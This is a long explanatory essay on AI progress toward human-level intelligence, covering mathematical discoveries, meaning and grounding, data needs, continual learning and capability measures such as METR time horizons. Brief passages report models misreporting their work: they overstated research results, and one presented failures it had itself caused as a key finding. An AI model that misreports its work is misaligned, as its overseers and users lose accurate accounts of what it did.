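The same model did very badly at inventing something in its makers' own field. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way to train AI, and compared their methods with a recent human one that neither had seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence about the ability to invent.

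In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the agents struggled with the research, not the programming, which is consistent with the pattern-recognition view.

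Progress has been uneven within mathematics too. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists look for solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution, and repeating the process gives more and more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinite families of solutions. This curve has rank one. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high.

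Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The previous increase, from 28 to 29, had taken people 18 years, from 2006 to 2024. But the AI-assisted searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and they did not settle whether ranks have a limit.

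### How much depends on an automatic check

Success and failure in these cases partly follow how easily the system, or someone else, can tell whether an attempt has worked:

| Task | How to tell whether an attempt works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules decide who won | AlphaGo beat the world's best players |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean checks every step | Proved, with guidance from a mathematician |
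| Jacobian conjecture | Direct calculation | Refuted |
| Minimum spanning trees | Experts check a written proof | Solved |
| Elliptic curves of high rank | Calculation, once someone has the solutions | Record raised with a known technique |
| A new training method | Experiments that cost time and money | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Open-ended research questions | Experts' judgement | Both results rejected |

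Checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Checks also protect people from their own mistakes. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a psychiatrist, describes believing he had settled a well-known problem about magic squares. When he used AI agents to put his argument into Lean, he discovered that the last step had no proof. Similarly strict checks could have helped the models in Epoch's test, which overstated their own results.

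An automatic check isn't strictly necessary, because three people checked the spanning-tree result. But a written proof is unusually easy for people to judge, since a careful reader can settle whether each step follows. An open-ended study also needs a worthwhile question, a fair experiment and the right conclusion, and experts can disagree about all three.

Being able to check ideas isn't enough for discovery either. A system also has to think of a good idea, and the cost of each check limits how many ideas it can try. Epoch's models could measure how well their methods worked, but only by running an experiment each time. If an experiment costs $10, then $5,000 pays for 500 attempts. If checking a short step of a proof costs a tenth of a cent, the same money pays for five million checks. The cost of checking doesn't explain the elliptic curves, though, because a computer can confirm a new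 record fairly easily.

When a system's answers can't be checked directly, a reward model can score them instead. This works only up to a point, because a system that makes enough attempts will also find bad answers that the reward model scores highly.

People who disagree about where AI is heading largely agree that it matters whether results can be checked. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Williams says the skill might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, which would leave us with models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch's result counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's view, since people can test a new training method, but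 Epoch tested two models that newer ones have already overtaken.

### Solving problems and understanding them

Twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has few uses of its own, but attempts to prove it led to a good deal of modern number theory. If a machine had simply supplied a proof in 1850, mathematics might have been worse off.

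OpenAI's October release gave their argument more force. Aaronson wrote the next day that people had understood hardly any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, and told him that OpenAI's proof felt like the work of someone "on psychedelics". Zador says many mathematicians have called such proofs sterile. He thinks people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads.

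One reply is that understanding can come later. Within two weeks of the October release, number theorists had worked out much of the quasi-Riemann proof, and Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that its implications were "staggering". Fukui notes that the full Riemann proof shrank from 17 million lines of code to about 76,000 in five days. Fukui also argues that computers have taken over only one of the referee's jobs, checking that a proof is correct. People still have to decide beforehand what the formal statement should be, and work out afterwards why it is true.

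The medallists' argument is about what mathematics is for, so it doesn't support the claim that AI cannot discover. It does point to choosing questions, a part of discovery that the 2026 results hardly test because people had chosen nearly all the famous problems. Claude's by-product in August is a small exception. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios (*AI is changing math*, 2026) that it showed AI could do interesting research as well as solve the specific problems people give it. Whether a question is worth asking is much harder to check than a proof, so choosing good questions is harder to train.

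Making the Riemann proof understandable has also been slower than shortening it. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that mathematicians can read, but it assumes the hard arithmetic estimate without proving it.

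## Meaning, data needs and lasting learning compared with people

Children learn to talk by interacting with people and things, hear far fewer words than a language model trains on, and keep learning throughout their lives. Sceptics have cited each of these differences as evidence that AI systems lack something important, even if they can prove many theorems.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They call the text itself form. Meaning, in their definition, is the relation between form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. They write it as a set of pairs:

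M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it, and intents are about things outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window opened. Text gives a model only the expression in each pair.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and linked by a telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place, which works well for small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. When a bear chases A,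 who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried the bear question on it.

The argument builds on the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up a word, then look up the words in its definition, and go on forever without finding out what any of them refers to. Harnad concluded that some symbols have to connect to something other than symbols, such as the sight of a horse. Bender and Koller add that children don't learn language from form alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and toddlers learned a new word from someone paying attention to the same object as they were, but not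 from someone behind a screen.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave this view its slogan. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, with no reference to meaning. They argue that the reader supplies any meaning the output seems to have, because people automatically look for a speaker's intent even when there is no speaker. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They don't think every such impression has to be wrong, however.

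### A prediction and a definition

The octopus argument combines a prediction about behaviour with a definition of meaning. The prediction was that people would eventually notice that a system trained on form didn't understand them, because they keep talking about new things and the system would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This prediction now looks wrong. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can discuss a device that nobody has built, so they must be doing something other than memorising replies.

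*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that, on Bender and Koller's account, a system that deals only with form fails to understand by definition, however good its replies are. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) stresses that their claim is one of principle, and criticises researchers who cite it as if it described a fault that better training could fix. Bender and Koller's comments on translation show how hard it would be for any performance to count against their claim. Some programs had learned to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

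The argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict text, and Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from richer data. In one of their examples, they take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, and say that a model can't learn this from code alone. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can reward a model for writing programs that produce the right outputs, which gives it information about how programs relate inputs to outputs. When people choose between a chatbot's responses, their choices also carry some information about what they wanted. So by Bender and Koller's standard, most current chatbots have had at least some training that could teach them meaning, even though most of their training is text prediction.

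Bender (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, and that programs for chess, translation or protein folding are separate systems built for separate purposes. That is true of many systems but less true of language models, since a single one can now translate, write programs and learn unfamiliar games.

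### Meaning from relations among words

Others reject the definition. van Duijn and colleagues describe an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice, a prime number or a quark, and people learn these words mostly through other words. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word can refer to something the speaker has had no contact with. People today can refer to the mathematician Peano because generations of people have used his name. A model trained on what those people wrote might also be able to refer to him.

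*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference and sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in sense, which is roughly how each phrase presents the planet. If meaning is only reference, a text-only model's words have none unless they acquire it indirectly, but they may have meaning if sense also counts.

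Relations among words can also contain a surprising amount of information about the world. Suppose someone knows three cities only as A, B and C, and has read that A is 340 km from B, B is 1,100 km from C, and A is 1,430 km from C. Given a map with unlabelled dots for London, Paris and Rome, they can work out that A is London, B is Paris and C is Rome, because no other matching fits the distances. Without the map, they would know the shape of the triangle the cities form but not where it is.

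Language models do learn shapes of this kind. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abdou and others, which found that text-only models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours. Gurnee and Tegmark decoded the coordinates of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama 2. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid world written as text, and it could then use direction words missing from the examples. This still worked when the researchers rotated the whole world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction, so the model seems to have relied on how directions relate to one another. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) matches word embeddings from language models to embeddings from vision models, accurately enough to find the right visual concept from the text embedding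 alone. The vision model serves the same purpose as the map with three dots.

Models seem to be able to learn quite a lot of the world's structure from text, though exactly how much is an empirical question. Whether a model that has learned this structure knows what "red" means without ever having seen a colour depends on the definition of meaning. In a 2022 survey, about half of language researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, comments on interviews with five experts, including Bender. Most of them said that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different. He suspects they couldn't explain the difference because they don't know how people attach meaning to words either.

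The parrot slogan also implies a testable claim, that models rely on which words tend to occur together. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages whose rules go against common patterns in text, and asked models to write in them without examples. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and most models followed most rules. A few translations matched the answer key exactly. The earlier experiment with nonsense words is also evidence against the claim. Zimmerman and colleagues present their result as proof that models can follow such rules at all, and don't claim that models understand as people do.

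Even so, a model's success can depend heavily on how likely the text is. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 deciphered a simple code 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely, but 13% of the time when it was unlikely. Newer reasoning models do much better, though likelihood still affects them. Researchers have also found that some models correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme but then fail to apply it, which would be very strange in a person.

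Many current models also take in images, and agents can act. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has received feedback on its use of the word "delete". This is close to what Harnad asked for, at least for files. But van Duijn and colleagues point out that such feedback reaches the model mostly as text in its context, and changes its weights only if developers train it further on a record of it. Even models trained on images have struggled with spatial relations as simple as "left of" and "under".

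### How many words a child hears

A language model needs a huge amount of text to learn all this. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or around 27 trillion words, which is about 270,000 times as many. The leading American companies don't publish how much text they train on.

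The comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. Much of the models' training text taught them things that no child learns, including over a hundred languages and far more facts than any one person knows. Children also get a great deal of information from sources other than words. Vision probably explains only part of the gap, though Yann LeCun has argued that it makes up the whole difference. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, that comes to 115 trillion bytes, compared with 72 trillion for Qwen3's training text at 2 bytes per token. But most of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk.

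Some researchers have tried training models on about as much language as a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits its main entrants to 100 million words. The first year's winning system did better on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words, though it went over its text many times and the tests covered only grammar and fairly simple language understanding. Learning English grammar evidently doesn't take trillions of words, so most of a large model's training text must go towards other things.

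In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one small child, and on what people said around him. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So it had learned links between words and things from a small fraction of one child's experience. But most of the words were names for everyday objects, which are the easiest to learn this way.

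### Learning puzzles from scratch

The ARC-AGI puzzles allow a similar test without language. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from random weights on about 1,000 puzzles for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in the first version of the benchmark, but only 7% in the second. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) reports 60.4% on the first version for a model that treats the puzzle grids as images and was trained only on ARC data. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* describes a system that does no training until it receives the puzzle it has to solve.

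These systems manage with so little data partly because of what their designers built in. The 67-cent model receives the position of each cell in the grid. When its developer gave it the cells in a single line instead, its score dropped to 24%. The developer also reluctantly made extra training examples by recolouring, turning and flipping the puzzles. Some built-in features matter less than their designers think. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested a small model that scored 32% on the first version of the benchmark and 2% on the second. Its two-level design made little difference compared with an ordinary transformer of similar size.

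### Does evolution explain the gap?

People also have built-in structure, because evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so it may be unfair to count only the words a child hears when comparing people with models. On this view, pretraining corresponds to both evolution and childhood, and it is fairer to compare how a person and an already trained model learn something new. By that standard the gap can disappear, at least in small games, since GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in about half as many actions as people did.

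But evolution can't have passed on much information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at 2 bits each is less than a gigabyte. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The genome has room for a general plan of the brain and some good ways of learning, but not for anything like a library of facts.

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said evolution could explain why people learn to see and move so quickly. He thought it could not explain why they are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He therefore suspected that people have a better way of learning in general. That seems plausible, but mathematics may also draw on older abilities, such as judging quantities and navigating.

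### Why new learning overwrites old skills

Developers keep a language model's weights fixed after release partly because changing them can damage what the model has already learned. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They trained a small network to add 1 to numbers, then trained it to add 2, and it quickly lost the ability to add 1.

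A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. The new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The second input is 0, so w₂ has no gradient, and training raises w₁ to 3. The network now does the new task perfectly but outputs 4 on the old one.

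The network could have handled both tasks with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Gradient descent didn't find these weights because the loss measured only the new task, so errors on the old one didn't increase it. If the training data had included both examples, gradient descent would have found them. Mixing old examples with new ones works well in large networks too, but developers have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

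Another approach is to make important weights harder to change. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind added a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty allowed one network to learn several Atari games in turn. But it wouldn't solve the two-weight example. Both weights matter equally to the old task, so the penalty would keep w₂ at 1 and leave w₁ somewhere between 1 and 3, which is wrong for both tasks. The method works better when different tasks depend on different weights.

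People forget things too, but learning Spanish doesn't usually wipe out their French. According to a widely held theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them later, partly during sleep, so that the rest of the brain can absorb them gradually alongside older memories. This is a lot like mixing old examples with new ones when training a network.

### Notes as a substitute for memory

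Current products mostly avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and relying on the context and the harness's saved notes. Van Duijn and colleagues compare these notes to a notebook that a person consults reliably, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued can count as part of that person's memory.

Notes in a model's context can even work better than training. A model trained on "A is B" often can't work out that B is A. For example, it may be able to name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. It doesn't have this problem when the facts are in its context.

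But a context holds far fewer words than a person deals with in a working life. Someone who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day at work gets through 5 million in a year of 250 working days. A context of a million tokens, which several models now offer, holds about 750,000 words, or less than eight weeks of such work. Longer contexts also take more computation, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. The harness can summarise old material, but that means choosing what to keep before it is clear what will matter.

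Some skills are also hard to put into words. A note that a client dislikes jargon is useful, but nobody becomes a good violinist just by reading instructions. The developer of the 67-cent model doubts that a harness will solve continual learning, which means continuing to add new knowledge and skills without losing old ones. For many office jobs, though, good notes might be enough, since people in those jobs also rely heavily on documents.

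### Recent work on continual learning

Newer methods update the weights with much less forgetting. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on older questions. After ordinary training, its score on those questions fell by 89%. A popular method that trains only a small addition to the weights reduced the drop to 71%. When the researchers used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most specific to the new facts, the drop was 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

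Other researchers have changed what the model trains on. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than imitation, because the model learns from its own attempts, which stay fairly close to what it already does. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a way to get this benefit from worked examples, without a reward. They use two copies of a model and put a worked example in the context of only one. The copy without the example writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the copy with the example. The model therefore learns to do without the example what it could already do with it. A model trained this way learned new skills better than with ordinary imitation, forgot much less, and could learn several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

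These results suggest that catastrophic forgetting comes from particular training methods and that better ones can greatly reduce it. But the experiments covered only a few skills or a limited set of facts, while an employee may learn on the job for decades. A company that let its model learn from every customer would also have to check what the model was learning, since some of it would be wrong and some malicious.

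### Learning from physical experience

There is no ready-made supply of robot experience as large as the web, so robots are a good test of how far knowledge from text and pictures carries over to action. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on web text and images and taught it to output a robot's movements as tokens. The resulting system, RT-2, succeeded 62% of the time in situations the robot's own training hadn't covered, compared with 32% for its predecessor. When researchers asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, RT-2 picked a rock, and it had learned what hammers are for largely from the web. The octopus couldn't do anything like this with A's sticks.

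In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes new to it, though it still made mistakes. This is a step towards Chollet's example of a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. Most of the robot's training examples came from other kinds of robot and from the web. Later that year, the company had robots practise tasks such as making espresso, then trained them on the results and on people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how much they got done in a given time. The robots learned in separate rounds of training, whereas a person can often improve from one cup to the next.

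## Judging how close AI is to human-level intelligence

A description of how a system works isn't enough to establish what the system can do. People who think deep learning is only pattern recognition often conclude that AI must be a long way from human-level intelligence. They may be right, but this doesn't follow from how they describe deep learning.

### The missing premise

To complete the argument, someone would have to show that learning patterns stops improving AI systems well below human ability, and that engineers won't soon find a way past that point. Critics have proposed several such limits. Two of the clearest were that AI systems would fail at unfamiliar tasks and that they couldn't make discoveries, but the evidence of 2026 counted against both. Others still look plausible. AI systems don't keep learning on the job as people do, and they are weak at research whose results are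 hard to check. But a gap in ability doesn't show whether researchers will need thirty years to close it or could close it next spring.

The history of chess programs shows that people can underestimate a machine because it doesn't think like them, and can also read too much into its success at one task. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which is nothing like how a grandmaster thinks, and it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who had dismissed it as mere calculation would have described its method correctly but underestimated how well it could play. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, although Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent.

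Hofstadter's mistake is natural, because abilities tend to go together in people. An adult who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly also remember yesterday's meeting and tell whether a chart is cluttered. In AI systems, one ability is much weaker evidence of the others. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the newsletter Latent Space reported its near-perfect scores on hard maths problems and ARC-AGI-3, and also that "Greg says AGI is here", apparently meaning OpenAI's Greg Brockman. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's maths index while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software.

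### Levels of AGI

Measuring the distance requires a definition of the destination. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in *Levels of AGI*, which compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
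| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" rates narrow and general systems separately. It classifies AlphaGo, which plays only Go, as "Virtuoso" narrow AI and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI".

The scale is useful because it replaces a yes-or-no question with a graded one, but it doesn't come with a test, and a system's rating depends on how many tasks it has to pass. Suppose a system performs at the 90th percentile or better on 60 tasks out of 100, at the 50th percentile on 30, and worse than an unskilled person on 10. If a level requires half the tasks, the system rates as expert. If it requires 80, the system rates only as competent, and if it requires 95, the system doesn't even reach the emerging level. Chollet's definition, based on how efficiently a system learns, could lead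 to a different answer.

### A profile of ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues offered something closer to an exam in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of human test results. Each ability is worth ten points:

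| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is more informative than the total. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on storing memories would score 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it would have a kind of amnesia. Fares Fourati proposed a scoring method that penalises weak spots, and it puts GPT-5 at about 24%. Neither this method nor the total is obviously correct, because how much a weakness matters depends on the job. For example, a translator could manage without the new long-term memories that a project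 manager needs.

These figures also go out of date quickly. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and later models reason about new problems far better. The score of zero for storing memories has probably stayed accurate longer, since developers still keep a model's weights fixed after release. Letting a model save notes wouldn't necessarily raise that score, because Hendrycks and colleagues treat such workarounds as a way of hiding the weakness.

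### Measuring ability by task length

Another approach expresses AI ability in hours of human work. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit evaluation group METR, timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it should succeed half the time. It comes from fitting a curve to the results, which has this form:

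chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long a task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and b = 1, a model should succeed on 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time people take, not the time the AI takes, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

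Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

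Longer tasks would help, but researchers first have to time people on them, which is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Tenfold increases in task length aren't equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. At the long end of the scale, Cotra doubts that many tasks are really a year long, because a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. Agents that could reliably do two-week jobs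 might therefore be able to split a project of almost any size between them. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because somebody still has to divide up the project and keep track of the whole.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's results to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people it timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee would often be much faster. Most of the tasks were also in software and had a clear, automatic test of success, which most jobs lack.

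In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in METR's latest update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

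### Why good scores don't mean finished work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The October round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one experiment, Astra set a text-length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

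Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index doesn't reflect this large difference in how well they work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which makes it harder for them to improve that output without help.

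A model can have a high average score without finishing any tasks, because a piece of work usually has to meet all its requirements. If a report has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, the report will be acceptable only 36% of the time. At 99%, it will be acceptable 82% of the time. So a small improvement in reliability can turn a model that needs constant correction into one that can do the job, and repeated failures aren't good evidence that success is far away. Something like this has already happened at Epoch, which dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Two Claude models also reached a contractor's standard, though not an employee's, at analysing a data centre.

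Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample. The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. When the index came out, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which newer models have since overtaken.

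That is a sixfold rise in successes, or a fall of about a seventh in failures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, so claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall depend heavily on the choice of scale. They also depend on the task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

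### Testing methods from psychology

Melanie Mitchell's proposal to borrow from research on babies and animals makes sense partly because those subjects can't explain their thinking either. A well-known experiment shows the kind of mistake she has in mind. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a wooden shape trying to climb a hill. In one scene a helper shape pushed it up, and in another a different shape pushed it down. Most babies then reached for the helper, which suggested an early moral sense. Damian Scarf and colleagues later noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the scene with the helper. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, babies preferred the shape that had pushed the climber down. In 2024 a much larger study across many laboratories found no preference for the helper.

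The precautions that follow from cases like this carry over directly to AI:

- Don't assume that a test measures the same thing in a machine as it does in a person. A bar exam assumes a candidate who also has common sense.
- Look for a simpler explanation of a success, and run a control that could rule it out.
- Vary the materials, as researchers did when they replaced Alice's siblings with friends.
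- Separate what a system can do from what it did in one set-up. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from a change of harness.
- Study the errors as well as the score, because they can reveal which method the system used.
- Repeat other people's experiments, and publish the results even when they are disappointing.

Quanta Magazine points out that the answers affect what people can trust AI to do and how closely they need to supervise it.

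### How past forecasts turned out

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. The Mayo Clinic had about 55% more in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. AI did get good at that, but radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

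Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, opens with Hinton's forecast. Marcus was right about the radiologists, but ChatGPT came out eight months later, and deep learning has continued to make substantial progress since. Marcus could fairly reply that he was criticising reliance on scale alone. Similar claims spread in late 2024, when reports suggested that ever larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains. These claims were partly right, but evidence that one method is slowing down doesn't show that the whole field is, and reinforcement learning was already producing rapid progress.

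Systematic records of forecasts seem at first to conflict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit among five settled predictions, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Hinton's forecast and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March she thought it would be over 100 hours.

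The ledger contains only five predictions, chosen from the most publicized, which are likely to be extreme. The two records may also differ because they cover different things. Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on well-defined tests, but expected it to take over whole jobs too soon.

### Where forecasters stand now

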